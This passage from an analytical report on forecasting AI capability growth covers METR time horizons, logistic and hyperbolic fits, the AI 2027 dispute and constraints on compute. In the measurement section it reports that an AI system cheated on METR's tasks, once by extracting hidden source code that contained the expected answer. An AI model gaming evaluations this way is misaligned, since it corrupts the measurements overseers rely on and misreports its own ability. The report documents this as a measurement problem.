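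The same theorem weakens one of Bellina and colleagues' claims. Their stepwise model predicts milestones in 2045 and 2065, and they pointed out that it continues past the supposed singularity of 2058. But each step, the time from one milestone to the next, is about two-thirds as long as the one before. The steps therefore add up to a finite time, and the model reaches infinity around 2103, or 2083 with Modis's original dates. A stepwise model avoids a singularity only if its steps cannot become arbitrarily short.

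Ord's conditions concern growth at levels nobody has observed, so no finite record can show whether growth will meet them. A quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is growing faster than any exponential, but if that pattern continues, its value is still finite at every date. A forecaster who fits a hyperbola to such data has assumed that a singularity exists and is using the data only to estimate its year.

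Ord thinks the generation time, or the length of each feedback round, probably has a lower limit, since experiments, training runs and chip factories all take time. Growth could then speed up while the rounds get shorter, continue as a faster exponential once they reach the limit, and finally level off. This could still be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

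## Extrapolating the recent growth of AI capabilities

Forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do research largely on their own often start from METR's time-horizon data, which go back only to 2019.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for four hours.

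Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe METR's procedure. METR has 228 tasks, broadly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores each answer. Typically, about four engineers make timed attempts at a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

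AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually several times each. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the system's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon h satisfies log₂ h = α/β. At 80% success the left side is 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon.

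The next table shows the main points in the series. Most of the figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| AI system | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
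| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months.

METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on the period they cover. In January 2026, METR introduced a revised set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems, and most of the new values fell within the margins of error of the old ones (METR, 2026). Using the revised tasks, METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% confidence interval 162–223 days) and 131 days since 2023 (107–161 days). Its estimate counting only from 2024 is 89 days.

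Claude Mythos Preview was the last system on that version of the chart. METR published a new version in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

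### From 12 hours to a working year

One possible milestone, chosen arbitrarily, is a task that would take one person a working year, or 2,000 hours. A system that completed such tasks half the time would not necessarily bring about a singularity. The milestone is 167 times the 12-hour time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of 7.4 doublings. How long those would take depends on which of METR's doubling times continues to hold.

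| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Wait from February 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | 1.8 years | late 2027 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 2.6 years | autumn 2028 |
| 196 days | 2019–2025 | 4.0 years | early 2030 |

Even large uncertainty about the present level makes a fairly small difference to the forecast. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, the wait is 3.1 years from the bottom of that range and 1.8 years from the top.

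By the date formula, a 20-year delay at a four-month doubling time requires a gap about 10¹⁸ times larger. The milestone would then be a task that would occupy everyone now alive for more than a hundred million years. AI milestones can therefore come decades later only if growth slows or the chart leaves out something that matters for the milestone.

For the working-year milestone to arrive in the autumn of 2048 rather than the autumn of 2028, the doubling time from now on would have to average about three years, more than eight times the 131-day doubling time since 2023.

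### A logistic curve fitted to the same data

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data supported a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading AI systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. Systems released around then had horizons of one and a half to two hours on METR's scale at the time. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, so the fit implied that horizons would level off at three to four hours.

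The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons measured in minutes, these correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes and then scored both curves on errors in minutes. METR had instead minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives an error of a factor of two the same weight whether the horizon is short or long.

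The difference is large because the horizons range from seconds to hours. If a curve predicts a horizon of one minute for a system whose true horizon is three seconds, it is wrong by a factor of 20 but by less than a minute. If its prediction is 10% too low for a system with a horizon of 150 minutes, it is wrong by 15 minutes, and the squared error is about 250 times larger. A score in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems. The logistic curve also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues scored both curves on the same 15 systems they had used to fit them.

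Ge and colleagues' other results confirm that these scores are weak evidence about the shape of growth. Their two-part model, which treats base models and reasoning separately, scored 204 with an S-curve for each part and 2,875 with an exponential for each. The exponential version could have nearly matched METR's simple exponential, which scored 340, with a tiny contribution from reasoning. It scored far worse because they fitted it by a different method, not because exponential growth is incompatible with the data.

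New measurements soon contradicted the single logistic curve, and an inflection point in June 2025 is no longer credible. METR's revised tasks had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by about 50%, so the curve's implied ceiling was perhaps five or six hours on the new scale. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

The model with two S-curves has not been ruled out. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, and the last system on the old chart dates from before the flattening. The new measurements also do not refute the more general claim that exponential growth will end unless new breakthroughs keep coming.

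The version of the paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, replaced the question in the original title with an assertion, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In the abstract, Ge and colleagues still say that they are not offering a rigorous forecast of their own and that the inflection point has passed, and they add a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. The new title is too strong, because evidence that a forecast is fragile does not establish that growth isn't exponential. By the time of the conference, METR had also published horizons several times higher than the fitted ceiling.

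Forecasters who expected the trend to continue also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 by December. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She did not take that number literally, though, because its margin of error was so wide.

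### Curves that reach infinity

Some forecasters have made the opposite error and seen an approaching singularity in the same data. In August 2025 a contributor to the forum LessWrong fitted METR's horizons with a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the near future. Another contributor, gjm, repeated the analysis and concluded that the hyperbola fitted worse than an exponential. Ge and colleagues recount that METR's original study had also compared the two curves and found that the exponential fitted substantially better.

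METR's later figures seem to fit a hyperbola better, since the doubling time is shorter in more recent periods. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. As a rough test, one can treat each of METR's averages as the doubling time in the middle of its period. The doubling time then falls from 196 days in mid-2022 to 131 in mid-2024, and the line reaches zero in mid-2028. If the second point is instead the average for the period since 2024, which is 89 days, the line reaches zero in early 2027.

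Changing the period by one year moves the predicted singularity by almost a year and a half. A single change of pace would also produce the three averages. If horizons had doubled every seven months until 2024 and every three months since then, later periods would give shorter averages even though the doubling time was constant within each phase.

There is also a dispute over faster-than-exponential growth in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Scott Alexander. One of these forecasts gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D days, infinitely many doublings take a total of 10D days, after which the horizon is infinite. With a first doubling of 131 days, this takes 3.6 years.

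In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. One of his objections was that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. The formula confirms this. Horizons of 12 hours and 12 seconds both become infinite after 3.6 years if they start with the same doubling time, so the present level, which METR measures, has no effect on the date of the singularity.

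The *AI 2027* forecasters accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised their model, but they defended the idea of accelerating growth. They argued that human experts can carry out projects of almost any length, so an AI system that could do everything those experts do would have an effectively unlimited time horizon, which exponential growth would never reach. They also argued that moving from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks.

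This is a reasonable argument that horizons will at some point grow faster than exponentially, but it does not establish when the acceleration begins or why each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last. That assumption shortens the wait for the working-year milestone only moderately, from 2.6 years to 1.9. It matters much more if the milestone is an unlimited horizon, which a plain exponential would never reach.

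### The choice of vertical axis

Other measures of AI progress show different trends from METR's chart. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024, by about 15 points a year, while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially.

The two records are consistent. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a gain of fifteen points a year equals three doublings a year, or one every four months. METR's formula, log₂ h = α/β, similarly implies that if ability α rises by equal amounts each year, the horizon h doubles at regular intervals. The same progress therefore looks linear on a chart of α and exponential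 on a chart of h.

In an August 2026 essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that neither scale is privileged. Stretching or compressing such a scale preserves the ranking of systems but changes the shape of the curve. This also affects the argument about S-curves, because a logistic curve plotted in hours has an inflection point, while its logarithm bends downwards throughout and has none. A claim that AI progress has passed its inflection point therefore means little without a stated scale.

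Dates for particular tasks are safer because the year in which an AI system first completes a task is the same on every scale of capability. The choice of scale still matters when a forecaster extends a curve to levels that no system has reached, because a straight line on one scale gives different dates from a straight line on another.

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in proportion to log₂ t, where t is task length, so each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing log₂ t with a flexible curve, which can rise faster in some places than in others, and fitting it to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although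 both are tenfold increases.

To check the new curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and used it to predict success on the rest. It did better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their accuracy measures. The gain came mostly from GPT-4-era systems, whose horizons fall in the flat region. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend.

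Their finding matters most for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the data. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate up to 2,000 hours. Suppose ability keeps growing at the pace that now doubles the horizon every 131 days. If difficulty does keep rising at the same rate, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to 2,000 in 2.6 years. This would take 4.8 years if each doubling of task length beyond 30 hours were twice as hard as the earlier ones, and 1.6 years if each were half as hard.

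### Reading the present level

METR warned in 2026 that time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To measure a system's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system can do and some that it cannot. Lee explains that METR had trouble putting an upper limit on Claude Opus 4.6's ability because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Cotra adds that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that it more often had to guess how long the very long ones take people.

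Repeating each task many times does not solve the problem. If repeated runs were independent, all of a system's attempts at a task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases under METR's formula. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83%. A system that solves a task once will usually solve it again, so more runs on the same tasks add less information than independent runs would.

Cheating by AI systems has made measurement harder still. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public system it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected such attempts and whether it counted them as failures, so the result could not show whether the trend had continued.

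These problems make it difficult to tell a real acceleration from noise. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Lee thinks it is unclear whether this speed-up was real or a statistical artefact. A slowdown that began in the summer of 2026 would have been just as hard to see on the old chart.

### Benchmarks and everyday research

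Even a perfectly measured time horizon could overstate what AI systems can do at work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because METR's tasks are too unrealistic and its sample of human testers is too small and biased. METR acknowledges many of the differences between its tasks and real work. Every task can be scored automatically, none involves working with other AI agents, and few penalize mistakes or require efficient use of a limited resource.

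If these differences only made every real task harder by a fixed factor, they would delay a milestone only briefly. According to Naam, experts who know a project well may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed. Dividing all horizons by ten to account for this would delay a milestone by 3.3 doublings, or 1.2 years at a doubling time of 131 days.

Naam believes that the gap is larger and growing. Using internal data released by the companies, he estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks up to about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from Epoch's index are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. Naam's more important claim is that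 OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than one would expect from the benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives success rates for tasks in two ranges of length. The table adds horizons calculated with METR's formula, assuming that every task's length is the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
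|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, but the implied 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. Success on long tasks improved a great deal and now falls less steeply as tasks get longer, so the calculation gives little improvement on the short tasks that systems complete reliably. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same pace on METR's own tests.

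If both rates continued, the 50% horizon at OpenAI would reach 2,000 hours in about four years and the 80% horizon in about twenty. The argument for a delay of decades could turn out to be right in this way, if AI systems kept getting better at succeeding sometimes but improved only slowly at doing real work reliably. The evidence for this is thin, because the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, the data cover only two dates, and a change of a few percentage points in either band would greatly change the result.

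AI systems' success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In METR's November update, AI systems had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train AI systems largely by rewarding success, which is easier when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. If choosing a research direction depends on judgement that such training does not improve, a milestone for autonomous research could come much later than METR's chart implies.

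### Reasons for growth to slow or speed up

The recent pace may be partly due to a one-time change in how companies use computing power. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, at first used a small share of the computing power for training, so a company could increase it tenfold without buying many more chips. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total computing power for training. Horizons might then grow at roughly their pre-2024 pace again.

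The total also faces limits. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 companies could do training runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, which would let training runs keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It found that electricity and chip production were the tightest constraints. If the estimate is right, power shortages would slow the trend mainly after the dates calculated above for the working-year milestone.

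Money could become a constraint sooner. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI services a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Growth of 62% a month for another year would take this to nearly $800,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list prices, but spending on that scale would still have to level off unless the systems became far cheaper to run.

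The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI systems now help to build their successors. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. If the growth of time horizons accelerated by the same factor, a doubling time of 131 days would fall to 69 days, and time horizons would grow from 12 hours to 2,000 hours in 1.4 years.

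Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal system estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The pace of progress has increased by far less, which suggests that much of the time they save does not lead to better AI. They may overestimate the benefit, or other parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments, may slow them down.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public record alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged growth. He thinks the unreleased systems that METR examined rule this out, but outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic had METR redact some key findings, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the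 acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

Even if AI has sped up research, the effect may not sustain itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models progress with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and comes to need less computing power quickly enough. Because new ideas get harder to find, each doubling of the total research done has to make AI at least twice as efficient. The central estimate is 2.1 times, just above the threshold.

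Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the simulated cases. The paper warns against treating this as a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments. A shortage of it could stop the feedback even if AI systems could do all the thinking.

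If computing power had stopped growing in February 2026, the working-year milestone would have moved from autumn 2028 to late 2031, based on the earlier estimate that the doubling time would lengthen to about 285 days. For the milestone to be delayed until the 2040s, progress in algorithms would also have to slow sharply.
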